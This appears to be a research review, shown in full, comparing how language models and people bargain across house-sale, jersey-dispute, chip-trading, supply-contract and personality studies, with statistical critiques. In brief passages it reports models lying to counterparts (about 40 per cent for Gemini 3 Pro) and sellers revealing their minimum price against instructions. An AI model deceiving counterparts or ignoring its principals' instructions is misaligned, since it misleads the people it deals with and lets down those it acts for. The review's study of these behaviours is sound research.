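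Shah and colleagues' anchor, d, is the middle of the fitted curve, although they describe it as the opening offer. For human buyers it was 230,500, more than they usually ended up paying, so it can't be where they usually opened. For buyers in all four models it was 225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and their offers stayed around there. Sometimes they had little reason to offer more, because sellers in three of the four models often revealed their minimum early on, although their instructions forbade it.

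Shah and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to label tactics, then merged the labels into 12 groups with the help of human annotators. Listening closely and asking sympathetic questions made up 30 per cent of people's tactics and less than 5 per cent of any model's. Setting a firm starting point and conceding gradually made up half of GPT-4.1 nano's tactics, but only 18 per cent of people's. Inventing another offer was rare among both people and models, at 3 per cent for people and 7 per cent for o4-mini.

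The difference in listening may be partly due to the medium, because the people talked and the models wrote. Speech is full of questions and small signs of attention that people leave out when they write. The numbers-only version is a fairer comparison, because both sides typed only figures. Prices there were much the same as in the conversations, with people again settling at 230,000 and the models at 225,000 to 228,000. So neither the spoken conversation nor the way the models write can explain the difference in price.

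The study also varied the parties' strength by giving them better or worse alternatives and more or less time. With a full description of the house, GPT-4.1 nano sold it for a median of 235,000 whether the seller was in a strong position or desperate, and GPT-4o mini sold it for 225,000 in both cases. There were no human data for these versions, but the models would match people only if a seller's desperation made no difference to the prices people agreed on. The prompts may partly explain the low prices, since they gave buyers a target of exactly 225,000.

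Small models sometimes make moves that people hardly ever make. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o mini buyer that offered $480 for a camera, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then went back to $480 and agreed. Human buyers generally raise their offers. A study that looked only at the final price would have missed this difference, and one that fitted a smooth curve to the offers might have missed it too.

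### Newer models and larger groups

Negotiations in the seven-player game Diplomacy also show both similarities and differences. Of the three models Li and colleagues studied, Magistral, the largest, was closest to people before any tuning. The furthest was a version of Llama that developers had trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning. It differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information about other players. Ordinary Llama of the same size was closer to people, so training for mathematics and code may have made the model worse at imitating human negotiators, though a single pair of models is only weak evidence for this.

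Every model in the jersey and house studies dates from 2024 or 2025 and is now several generations old. Nobody has yet published a rerun of either comparison with models from 2026. Newer models might well keep their reservation prices secret, since that only requires following instructions. It is harder to guess whether they would argue about the facts before making proposals. Binz and colleagues found that newer assistants can be worse at predicting people, so the gaps may not have closed.

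The nearest thing to newer evidence is a simulation without a human comparison group. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation over 15 turns, after which an authority would decide any open issues. The models included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When the agents did not keep a structured private record of the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement.

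GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on made a counterproposal on every turn of all 45 runs and never softened its position. DeepSeek behaved much more like a human negotiator. In a scenario about electricity cuts, its agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same path. Yet all 15 ended without agreement, a problem that checking only for varied and flexible moves would have missed. Claude had the opposite fault in the jersey dispute, where its pairs almost always settled.

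Negotiators in Andric's set-up lost little by holding out because the authority would decide anyway, so human groups might also have been stubborn. But simple programs that conceded as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs under the same rules, so a deal was readily achievable. When the models kept notes on each side's concessions and the open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement, nearly all of them by compromise. The models had almost always failed to agree before this change in note-taking, which would hardly affect most people.

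This may be because understanding the other side and acting on that understanding are separate skills. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models can accurately infer what their counterpart wants without turning it into a plan that lasts several turns. People have this difficulty too, but the jersey dialogues suggest they at least change their approach during the conversation.

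Transcripts that differ from human ones can still be useful for building software agents. *METRO* (2026) used 500 dialogues written by GPT-5 as a source of bargaining tactics for an agent and judged them a workable substitute for human transcripts when experts are hard to recruit. Leaving out confused and abrupt dialogues helps an agent, which benefits from examples of good bargaining, but researchers studying how people bargain need those dialogues in their data.

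The early concessions in the jersey dispute are therefore a finding about three models under one prompt. GPT-5.2 conceded nothing in a different negotiation, and a researcher who made it tougher because of the jersey results would have made its behaviour even less human.

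## Do offers, acceptances and outcomes match?

Models could negotiate differently from people and still reach the same deals, which would be enough for some research. An economist measuring how much of the possible gain bargainers fail to realise, for example, may not care what they say to each other. The best test so far is the trading game of Qian and colleagues, because the models started from exactly the same positions as the people.

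### A trading game for three players

Each of the three players starts with ten chips of every colour, and there are two, three or four colours depending on the version. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. For every other colour, each player has a private value drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. Players know this range but not each other's private values.

Players take turns proposing trades, three times each. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another, and the other two players decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, the computer picks one at random. Everyone can see how many chips each player holds and earlier proposals, but nobody can send messages. At the end, players earn the increase in the value of their chips, or nothing if the value fell.

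Suppose Ann values blue chips at 20 cents each and Ben values them at 90, while both value green chips at 50. If Ann trades five blue chips for five of Ben's green ones, she gives up $1.00 and receives $2.50, a gain of $1.50. Ben gives up $2.50 and receives $4.50, a gain of $2.00. Together they gain $3.50, or 70 cents for each blue chip Ann gives Ben. If Ann instead offers eight blue chips for the same five green ones, her gain falls to 90 cents, Ben's rises to $4.70, and their total gain rises to $5.60. The more generous offer reduces Ann's gain but increases the total because Ben gets more of the blue chips, which he values more than she does.

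Qian and colleagues had 24 groups of people play each version twice, for a total of 144 games and 1,296 proposals. Participants received the gain from one of their two games in cash. The researchers then replayed each game with three copies of GPT-4o or three copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, using May 2024 versions of both models. They also wrote a conventional program to play the game. It revised its estimates of the other players' values after every acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade from which it expected the largest gain.

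Each group's score was its total gain divided by the largest total possible without leaving any player worse off. No group could expect to reach that maximum, since calculating it requires knowing every player's private values.

| Share of the maximum gain | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
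| Conventional program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the maximum and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the samples are too small to establish a close match. Judging by the standard errors, GPT-4o's true average could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points below people's to 13 above, and halving that range would take about four times as many games. Gemini scored far below people in the same games, so GPT-4o's result is weak evidence about language models in general.

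### Generous offers and even ones

People and GPT-4o made different offers. In the three-colour games, people's accepted offers gave an average of 1.04 chips for each chip requested, while GPT-4o's gave 1.77. People earned an average of $1.21 from each accepted offer they made, but GPT-4o earned only 44 cents. GPT-4o left much of the gain to its trading partners, which were also GPT-4o. They usually accepted, whereas people refused each other's offers more often.

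The number of chips is only a rough measure of generosity, because players naturally give away the colours they value least. A proposer can profit by trading two low-value chips for one high-value chip. The proposers' gains in money don't have this problem, and they also show GPT-4o keeping less. In the two-colour games, Gemini lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted offers, even though its prompt told it to propose only profitable trades.

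A high acceptance rate could mean that the offers were generous or that the players receiving them were easily satisfied. These explanations are hard to separate when every player in a group is the same model. Everyone could easily see whether an offer was profitable, because the screen showed people what their chips would be worth after the trade and the prompt told models how much they would gain or lose. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 received offers from people and accepted low ones about as often as people did. That was a different game and a much newer model, but the result suggests that generous offers may explain more of the difference than willingness to accept.

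Two groups can reach the same total gain in different ways. Suppose a human group and a simulated group each propose nine trades. The human group completes five and gains $1.40 from each, while the simulated group completes seven and gains $1.00 from each, so both gain $7.00. Now suppose the experimenter charges a group 50 cents for every refused offer, and nobody changes their behaviour. The human group pays $2.00 for its four refusals and ends up with $5.00, while the simulated group pays $1.00 for its two and ends up with $6.00. The simulation therefore underestimates the charge's cost to the human group by half.

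Qian and colleagues interpret the people's even trades as a sign of fairness, which is plausible because a player who doesn't know the others' values may well think that one chip for one chip is fair. But some participants may have offered even trades because these were simple to work out. When participants described their strategies afterwards, 112 descriptions were about making the most money and only 56 were about cooperating. They also rated themselves on a scale from 1 (highly competitive) to 10 (highly collaborative), and the average was between 5 and 6.

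GPT-4o matched people's total gains but not their offers. Two smaller models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the usual ratio in people's offers, but their groups gained much less than the human groups. About 90 per cent of their offers were one chip for exactly one other chip. Such small trades limit the gains because a group has only nine turns. Ann and Ben create only 70 cents by trading one chip each, compared with $3.50 by trading five each.

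GPT-4o's willingness to trade also had a drawback. Qian and colleagues found that the models made early trades that left them without the chips needed for a better one later slightly more often than people did. The conventional program asked for more than it gave and had many offers refused, but it still produced the largest total gains, so frequent refusals don't prove that a group is bargaining badly.

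A three-player game without conversation is quite different from a negotiation between two people, but it is still relevant because every completed trade is between two players, one who chose the offer and one who accepted it. With no messages, the difference in generosity can't be due to what the models say or how they say it.

Acceptance rates from three-player games don't carry over to two-player negotiations. If two recipients each independently have a 50% chance of accepting an offer, it succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a single recipient. A player may also accept a mediocre offer for fear that the third player will take it.

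How the gains are split may differ too. In the trading game everyone proposes three times, so a player who gives a lot away also receives generous offers from the others. In a sale, each side keeps the same role throughout. If a model concedes more in one role than in the other, the price will favour one side, as it did when simulated house sellers settled for less than human sellers had.

### Supply contracts between two parties

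Supply chain research allows a comparison with fixed roles. In *Private Information and Dynamic Bargaining in Supply Chains* (Davis and Hyndman, 2021), people played a supplier and a buyer, and in some cases only the supplier knew the production cost per unit. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu ran a similar experiment with pairs of models and compared the results with Davis and Hyndman's. A supplier and a retailer had to agree on a wholesale price and an order quantity before they knew how many customers there would be.

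In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe forming eight groups of three supplier agents and three retailer agents, and changing the prices and costs at random between negotiations. IESEG's seminar announcement, *Talking Terms* (2024), describes the participants as GPT assistants, so at least the early experiments used models that are now several generations old.

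The models behaved broadly like people and seemed to follow simple rules about when to make an offer and when to concede. Like people, they did better when both sides knew the supplier's cost. The main difference was that they agreed more readily. Kirshner and colleagues attribute this to a short-sighted view that "any agreement is better than no agreement". They suspect that helpfulness training causes it, but this is still unproven. The extra agreements helped the simulated supply chains achieve more of the possible joint profit, but may also have made the split less equal. When costs were high, the simulated suppliers tended to accept less profitable deals than people did.

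Accepting low offers can increase both efficiency and inequality. Imagine ten pairs, each with 100 dollars to divide. In eight pairs the retailer offers an even split, and in the other two the retailer offers the supplier only 10 dollars. Human suppliers accept the even splits and refuse the two low offers, so the pairs achieve 80 per cent of the possible profit and every deal is equal. Simulated suppliers accept every offer, so the pairs achieve 100 per cent of the possible profit, but two of the deals are very unequal. On average, simulated suppliers earn 42 dollars instead of 40, and the retailers they deal with earn 58 instead of 40.

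The human suppliers average 50 dollars across completed deals, and the simulated suppliers average 42. To a researcher who looked only at those deals, the simulated retailers would seem to have bargained harder, although the offers were identical. The whole difference comes from two deals that people would have refused.

Kirshner and colleagues took their human results from an earlier experiment, so differences in the set-up could explain some of the gaps or hide others. "Broadly human-like" is also a weaker finding than a match on every measure. Still, the study compares agreement, price, quantity and division in two-party negotiations, and it points to the same problem as the trading game, which is that total gains can match or exceed people's because models accept deals that people would turn down.

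### Do stronger models match people better?

These differences might disappear as models improve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a large recent experiment, covers 9,840 negotiations between models, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. It compares them with what game theory prescribes instead of with human data. Liang and Xu chose this benchmark because they wanted to know whether agents serve the firms that use them.

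In their game, a seller can produce goods for 30 each, and a buyer can resell them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect about 80 customers or about 40. The two sides have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. If the buyer expects 40 customers, an order of 40 units for 1,680 gives each side an expected profit of about 480. If the same buyer ordered 80 units for 3,000, they would sell only about half of them and lose around 600.

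In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9 per cent ended in agreement. The table divides the models into three tiers, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in the top tier and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B in the bottom one.

| | Bottom tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
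| Share of possible joint profit | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 |
| Contracts that lost money for one side | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

Stronger models negotiate better by these measures. They almost never miss a profitable deal or accept a losing one, although they take longer than the theoretical optimum of 1.25 rounds. As they improve, they get closer to the theoretical ideal, but people often fall short of it. In the jersey dispute, for instance, 13 per cent of human pairs walked away, and researchers can't learn why people do this from a model that always reaches a deal.

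The weaker models' mistakes also don't show that they are more human. Agreeing to a losing contract in one negotiation out of five may be as unusual for people as never doing so. Liang and Xu had no human participants, so their experiment can't show which is closer to human behavior.

Agreement rates are a poor way to tell strong models apart. *TERMS Bench*, a test of 13 models, found that the leading ones nearly always close a deal but differ in how much they gain from it. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the buyer's average share of the profit was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. It ranged from 53 to 91 per cent among the Alibaba models. The buyer's share also changed with the format, rising from 42 to 51 per cent when GPT-5-mini could exchange only numbers and no messages.

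With results this varied, a researcher who tries enough models will probably find one that matches people. If human buyers took 50 per cent on average, Google's models would look like good substitutes, and if they took 40 per cent, OpenAI's would. A match found this way is weak evidence that the model will match people in the next negotiation, as is a match found by trying many prompts.

### Skill and human likeness

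*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) directly compares recent models with people. The human negotiators were students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, 23 pairs negotiated a job offer with several issues and averaged 0.874 on a scale of joint gain.

Thirteen models then did the same exercise, each bargaining with a copy of itself 20 times. They bargained with and without a planning aid, which had them track what the other side seemed to want and set goals for each round. The table shows six models, with their distance from the students' average in brackets.

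| | Without the planning aid | With the planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 (+0.086) | 0.970 (+0.096) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 (+0.050) | 0.941 (+0.067) |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 (−0.020) | 0.962 (+0.088) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 (−0.069) | 0.895 (+0.021) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 (−0.074) | 0.903 (+0.029) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 (−0.120) | 0.860 (−0.014) |

Without the aid, Grok-3 was closest to the students, though it was neither the newest model nor the best. The aid improved all six models' scores. It brought GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini closer to the students but moved GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Grok-3 further away. Better negotiating makes a model's results more like people's until it reaches the human level, and further improvement then makes them less alike.

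The human level depends on which people a researcher compares with the models. These students had just spent a semester studying negotiation. If untrained people achieved less, different models would be closest to them. With only 23 pairs, the students' average is also uncertain by about 0.035 in either direction, which is more than the difference between their average and those of several models.

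The models were not typical either. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept those that reliably walked away when no deal could benefit both sides and could complete the job exercise successfully. This is a sensible way to find good negotiators, but it removes models that often break off a promising negotiation or accept a bad deal, and a researcher studying people might want some of those failures.

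Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate against GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus. In a hiring exercise with seven issues, the students, who had been specially coached for it, took 53.8 per cent, but the difference from an even split was not statistically significant. GPT-5 did well in both exercises, but neither result shows that it negotiates as students do. The students always played the seller in the property sale, so part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer. The near-tie in the hiring exercise shows only that neither side clearly outbargained the other, which can happen even when two negotiators use completely different methods.

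Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 achieved significantly higher joint gains than the student pairs in the job exercise. But when they negotiated with other models, Gemini's lie rate was about 40 per cent and Grok-4's was about 11 per cent. At least one of them must therefore lie at a rate well away from the human rate, whatever that is.

A model can also differ from people in ways that have little to do with ability. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* reports that in the ultimatum game some models behave almost as theory predicts for self-interested players, others behave much like people, and others offer the responder more than half. People rarely do this, and it makes no sense for a player who wants money. In the house sale, Shah and colleagues found that better models were no better at bargaining, though all four models they tested were small. So greater general ability doesn't guarantee better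 negotiating in every setting, let alone more humanlike negotiating.

The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025. If later models are better at finding trades that benefit both sides, they are probably even further above the students' average. A strong model might imitate an average negotiator well if asked to do that instead of trying to win, but none of these experiments tested this, since their prompts told the models to do as well as they could.

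### A buyer that lowers its offer

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) describes another buyer that, like the camera buyer, lowered its own offer. GPT-4o mini was buying a bicycle from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The seller asked for $450 and later came down to $400. The buyer offered $350, and the seller suggested $375. Most people would then accept or offer something between $350 and $375. GPT-4o mini offered $340 and still got a deal.

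This was more likely a mistake than a tough tactic. The buyer's private reasoning described $375 as above its budget, although the study lists a budget of $400 for the bicycle. Oh and colleagues report that small models often make moves like this one, and they expect that a human seller would refuse to go along. No human seller took part to test this prediction, but it is reasonable because a buyer who goes back on an offer seems to be acting in bad faith, and people regularly give up money to punish unfair treatment.

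If 90 per cent of simulated pairs and 90 per cent of human pairs made a deal, the deal rates would match perfectly, even if some of the simulated deals depended on a buyer making a move that people avoid and a seller tolerating it. The two departures from human behaviour would cancel out. The match could disappear if a researcher corrected only one of these departures, for example by using a better model for the seller.

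### Questions that matching outcomes can answer

A match in outcomes is enough when a researcher needs only the outcome and the negotiations of interest closely resemble those already checked. Suppose the researchers behind the trading game wanted to repeat it with new participants and had to budget for the bonuses. They would need to know roughly how much a group gains in total, but not how the players reached that total, and GPT-4o's results would have given them a good estimate.

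The same match would mislead someone who wanted to advise negotiators. Most people who want such advice care about their own share, and the total gain doesn't show how the proposer and the recipient divided it. A trainer who studied the GPT-4o groups' transcripts might conclude that giving almost two chips for each one received is a good strategy. Human proposers made much less generous offers and earned nearly three times as much from each accepted trade.

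Matching totals under one set of rules is also weak evidence that they will match under another. As the number of colours rose from two to four, people's share of the maximum fell by 6 points and GPT-4o's fell by 15. The samples are too small to show that this difference is real. But someone using GPT-4o to estimate how much a more complicated negotiation lowers people's results might get a drop more than twice as large as the human one, even though people and GPT-4o had the same average in the four-colour games.

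Even for questions about outcomes, matching the average may not be enough. If every simulated pair agrees on a price of 50, while half of the human pairs agree on 40 and half on 60, the averages are identical. But a firm that used the simulation to predict how often its staff would pay more than 55 would conclude that they never would, when half of them would. However, outcomes between models don't always vary less than outcomes between people. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and coworkers in which people wrote instructions for the agents that bargained on their behalf, and the results varied more than those of human pairs.

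A useful comparison of outcomes in two-person negotiations would include how often pairs agree, what each side gains and how widely the results vary. Kirshner and colleagues come closest, since they compared prices, quantities, efficiency and the supplier's share with human results. If they had looked at efficiency alone, the models would have seemed better negotiators than people, and they would have missed the suppliers who accepted poor deals.

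## Do the same causes have the same effects?

Most bargaining experiments measure what happens when one thing changes, such as the seller's opening price. An error that is the same in every condition cancels out when the conditions are compared, so it usually matters more that the models reproduce the effect of the change than that their average results are realistic. Experimenters have to test separately whether the models reproduce the effect.

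*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) showed that how well a model predicts people's answers is a poor guide to how well it estimates the effect of an intervention on those answers. Li and Ji had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on encouraging climate action. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, which is about as accurate as simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of how much each intervention changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

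Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best matched the participants who had received no intervention. With that prompt, the estimates of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Similarly, a negotiation researcher who adjusts a persona prompt until the simulated prices look human may make the simulated experiment less accurate.

By contrast, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models could reproduce effects without matching how people's decisions were distributed. It repeated nine laboratory experiments on business operations with 11 models, and the largest Qwen model reproduced the hypothesis tests in seven of the experiments.

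### Personality in the jersey dispute

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* is the most direct test in negotiation dialogue. It used the jersey dispute to examine whether personality affects simulated bargainers as it affects people, based on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness (being cooperative and considerate), conscientiousness, neuroticism (being easily worried or upset) and openness to experience. As in their 2025 study, Kwon and colleagues sampled the agents' profiles from the participants' traits and described each trait with three adjectives, at one of six levels.

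They looked at three outcomes for each bargainer: the points won, whether the bargainer accepted an offer, and whether the bargainer stayed instead of walking away. For each outcome they fitted the regression

outcome = β₀ + Σ βⱼ × (own trait j) + Σ γⱼ × (partner's trait j) + δ × role,

where role is −1 for the buyer and +1 for the seller. Each coefficient gives the change that goes with one more unit of a trait when the others stay the same. For the two yes-or-no outcomes, the coefficients are changes in log odds. The table shows the most informative ones, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

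| | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own agreeableness, on points won | 0.69 | −4.38* | −2.50* | −4.48* |
| Partner's agreeableness, on points won | −0.01 | 0.81 | 3.05* | 0.58 |
| Own neuroticism, on accepting | −0.26* | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Own extraversion, on accepting | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.17* | 0.12 |
| Role of seller, on points won | −3.21* | 16.85* | −12.05* | −5.31* |
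| Role of seller, on accepting | 0.49* | −0.22* | −0.47* | −0.20 |

No trait predicted how many points people won, but in all three models agreeable agents won fewer. Claude agents also won more points when their partner was agreeable. Neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and the coefficient of −0.26 would turn an even chance of accepting into about 44 per cent. Neuroticism had no clear effect on acceptance in any of the models. Claude's acceptances depended on extraversion instead, and those of the other two models did not depend on any trait.

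Agreeableness may have such a strong effect because a model treats the adjectives as instructions. An agreeable person who bought the wrong jersey still wants the refund, but a model told to be very agreeable may give way. Li and Ji found something similar in their climate data, where belief was more closely tied to action in the simulated answers than among people. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.39 in the simulated answers and only 0.11 among people.

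Blunter personas have even larger effects. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 sales between six models, with the usual limits of 40 and 60. Sellers with a competitive persona got an average price of 56, those with a cooperative one got 44, and those with no persona got 48. But the competitive persona came with instructions to bargain aggressively, so the gap partly measures how well the models followed those instructions. The study had no human group, so it doesn't show how much a competitive temperament helps a person.

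### Are the effects really different?

Kwon and colleagues mostly compare people and models by listing which coefficients are significant in each. This doesn't test whether the effects differ, because two nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, and two very different ones can both be insignificant. The proper test is to put the human and simulated data in one regression and estimate the difference between the two effects.

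The published p-values allow a rough version of that test. The human coefficient for agreeableness and points has a standard error of about 1.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −2.6 to 4.0. The coefficients for GPT-4o mini and Gemini are well outside that range, and each differs from the human coefficient by nearly three standard errors. Claude's −2.50 is just inside the range and doesn't differ significantly from the human coefficient. So there is good evidence that agreeableness affects points differently in GPT-4o mini and Gemini than in humans, but only weak evidence for Claude. This comparison assumes that one unit of a trait means the same thing in both datasets, which is doubtful because the human scores came from a questionnaire and the simulated ones from a scale of adjectives.

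The results on walking away show the problem more clearly. Neuroticism was a significant predictor for Gemini, with a coefficient of −0.18, while no trait was significant for people. Yet the human coefficient for neuroticism was 0.52, almost three times as large and in the opposite direction. It wasn't significant because only about 32 of the 248 human dialogues ended in a walk-away. Kwon and colleagues suggest that people's decisions to stay depended more on context than on personality, but there are too few walk-aways to tell.

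The coefficients for acceptance are also odd. In people, a bargainer's own neuroticism has a coefficient of −0.26 and the partner's has 0.27. In the models, the two coefficients are exact opposites for every trait. This happens when each deal enters the regression twice, once from each side, and exactly one side accepts. Whatever makes one side more likely to accept must then make the other less likely to.

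Kwon and colleagues interpret the human result as two findings, that neurotic people hesitate to commit and that their partners may try to appease them. If each deal does appear twice, there is only one finding, and it is about who closed the deal, so it doesn't show that neurotic people reach fewer agreements. The coefficients for walking away mirror each other in the same way, which suggests that they describe which side left after a dispute had broken down.

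That one finding could be due to chance. After allowing for the mirroring, the human data provide about 20 separate tests of a trait against an outcome. At the 5 per cent level, about one of them would be expected to be significant even if personality had no effect, and one was, with a p-value of 0.026. The effect of agreeableness in the models is much less likely to be due to chance, with p-values below 0.001 in all three.

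Two rows from the same dialogue are not independent, and a regression that treats them as independent can give standard errors of the wrong size. The supplement describes the standard errors for the strategy measures as robust, which usually means they allow for unequal variance but not for correlation between partners. The usual remedy is to cluster the errors by dyad, as *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) does for 161 dyads in an experiment with human negotiators.

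The lack of clustering probably matters little for the personality coefficients. If partners' personalities are unrelated, as they should be under random pairing, the link between their outcomes tends to average out. Clustering matters more for the effect of role, because every dialogue has exactly one buyer and one seller. If one side's gain is usually the other's loss, an unclustered regression understates the uncertainty about the gap between them. The gap in points between human buyers and sellers (p = 0.021) might not be statistically significant with clustering.

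Role nevertheless produced the biggest mismatch in the study. The roles are coded −1 and +1, so the gap between them is twice the coefficient. Human sellers won about 6 points fewer than buyers. GPT-4o mini's sellers won 34 points more, while Claude's won 24 fewer and Gemini's 11 fewer. If both sides had the same personality, the seller rather than the buyer would accept in about 62 per cent of human deals, compared with 38 per cent of Claude's. A researcher who used GPT-4o mini to find out which side the scenario favours would get the wrong answer by a wide margin, whatever the agents' personalities.

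Kwon and colleagues also built part of the human pattern into the simulations. They set the value each agent placed on an apology according to its agreeableness, using a coefficient of 2.13 from a regression on the human data, and assigned the other priorities at random. This made the profiles more realistic, but if agreeable agents hold out for an apology as agreeable people do, the match is partly a result of this setting. The setting may also affect how many points agents score, because an agent that puts more of its 100 points on an apology loses more when it doesn't get one, even if it bargains the same way. Simulations with priorities assigned independently of personality would show how much of the agreeableness effect comes from the agents' behaviour.

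Some effects did match. Disputes involving extraverts contained more threats and appeals to rules, with a coefficient of 1.74 for people, 0.95 for GPT-4o mini and 1.07 for Gemini. The human figure is uncertain enough that the models' effects could be the same size as the human one. Agreeable buyers, but not agreeable sellers, were less likely to accept in both the human and the GPT-4o mini disputes, though both buyer results only just reached significance.

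The matches on a bargainer's own extraversion and on the partner's may really be one match, because the researchers may have calculated the competitive share for the whole dialogue instead of for each speaker. Competitive statements consist of appeals to power and to rights, so the coefficients for those two should add up to the coefficient for competitive statements. For the effect of role in GPT-4o mini, they are 4.3 and 7.6, but the coefficient for competitive statements is 0.5. Calculating the share for the whole dialogue would explain this discrepancy, and also why the two extraversion coefficients are almost the same.

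### Evidence from other experiments

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) tests cause and effect more broadly than one study of personality can. It repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects but also produced significant results for 68 to 83 per cent of the original null results, depending on the model.

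The simulated effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones, measured by Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For example, a human correlation of 0.20 has a z of about 0.20. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives 0.51, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47, so a weak relationship becomes a fairly strong one. Cui and colleagues point out that simulated answers may contain less noise. That would make any real difference stand out more, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs to know how large an effect is in people.

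The models did worse on interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, reproducing only 46 to 63 per cent of them. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), which covered 133 published findings about media, simulated participants reproduced 76 per cent of main effects and 27 per cent of interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so not all of this gap is due to the models. It is still a problem for research on dyads, where the interesting question is often an interaction, such as whether dominance still helps a negotiator when the other side is dominant too.

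Counting successful replications has another weakness. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared simulations with a forecast that every treatment does nothing. Researchers often call a simulated effect equivalent to a human one if the difference between them is reliably smaller than some margin. If the human effect is b, with a standard error of SE, the forecast of no effect passes this test whenever

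|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin.

When a human effect is small and well measured, a simulation can pass without responding to the treatment at all. Shao and colleagues checked GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed 58 of 156 comparisons, and a forecast of no effect also passed 42 of those 58. GPT-4 showed some real skill in the other 16, since a simulation that ignored the treatments would be expected to pass fewer than two of them by luck.

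In the jersey dispute, the same calculation for the effect of agreeableness on points, |b| + 1.645 × SE, gives 0.69 + 1.645 × 1.67, or about 3.4. A program that ignored personality would therefore count as matching people if the margin were 4 points. If the margin were below 2.7 points (1.645 × 1.67), no separate simulation could pass, however accurate, because the human effect is too uncertain.

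Shao and colleagues also tested a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments that told people how many of their compatriots support action on climate change. The model passed three of four tests on people's intentions to speak up, but the forecast of no effect passed all four. Sonnet's simulated beliefs correctly changed more for people who had underestimated support more, but the changes were too small. The message shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated beliefs by only 0.065. Older models tended to exaggerate effects, but correcting for that by shrinking every simulated effect by the same factor would have made Sonnet's error worse.

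### Anchors, anger, power and gender

No study from 2026 seems to have varied a classic cause in negotiation, such as anger or the opening offer, in both human pairs and matched simulated ones. The closest is Kirshner and colleagues' supply-chain experiment, where revealing the supplier's cost improved results for models, as it had for people. Most other studies include only simulations.

In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) built a system that designs and runs such experiments by itself. Given only the phrase "two people bargaining over a mug", it chose the buyer's budget, the seller's lowest acceptable price and the seller's attachment to the mug as possible causes of a deal. It then had pairs of GPT-4 agents negotiate under all 405 combinations of values for these causes. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget made a deal 3.7 percentage points more likely, and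 each extra dollar in the seller's lowest acceptable price made it 3.5 points less likely.

These two effects are mostly arithmetic. The buyer could afford the seller's minimum in 45 of the 81 combinations of prices, or 56 per cent, and half of all the negotiations ended in a deal. Any bargainers who made a deal exactly when the prices allowed one would have produced much the same result. Only the effect of the seller's attachment is evidence about behaviour. Each step on a five-step scale of attachment, from none to extreme, made a deal 2.5 percentage points less likely, with a p-value of 0.044. The same effect is plausible in people, but nobody checked for it.

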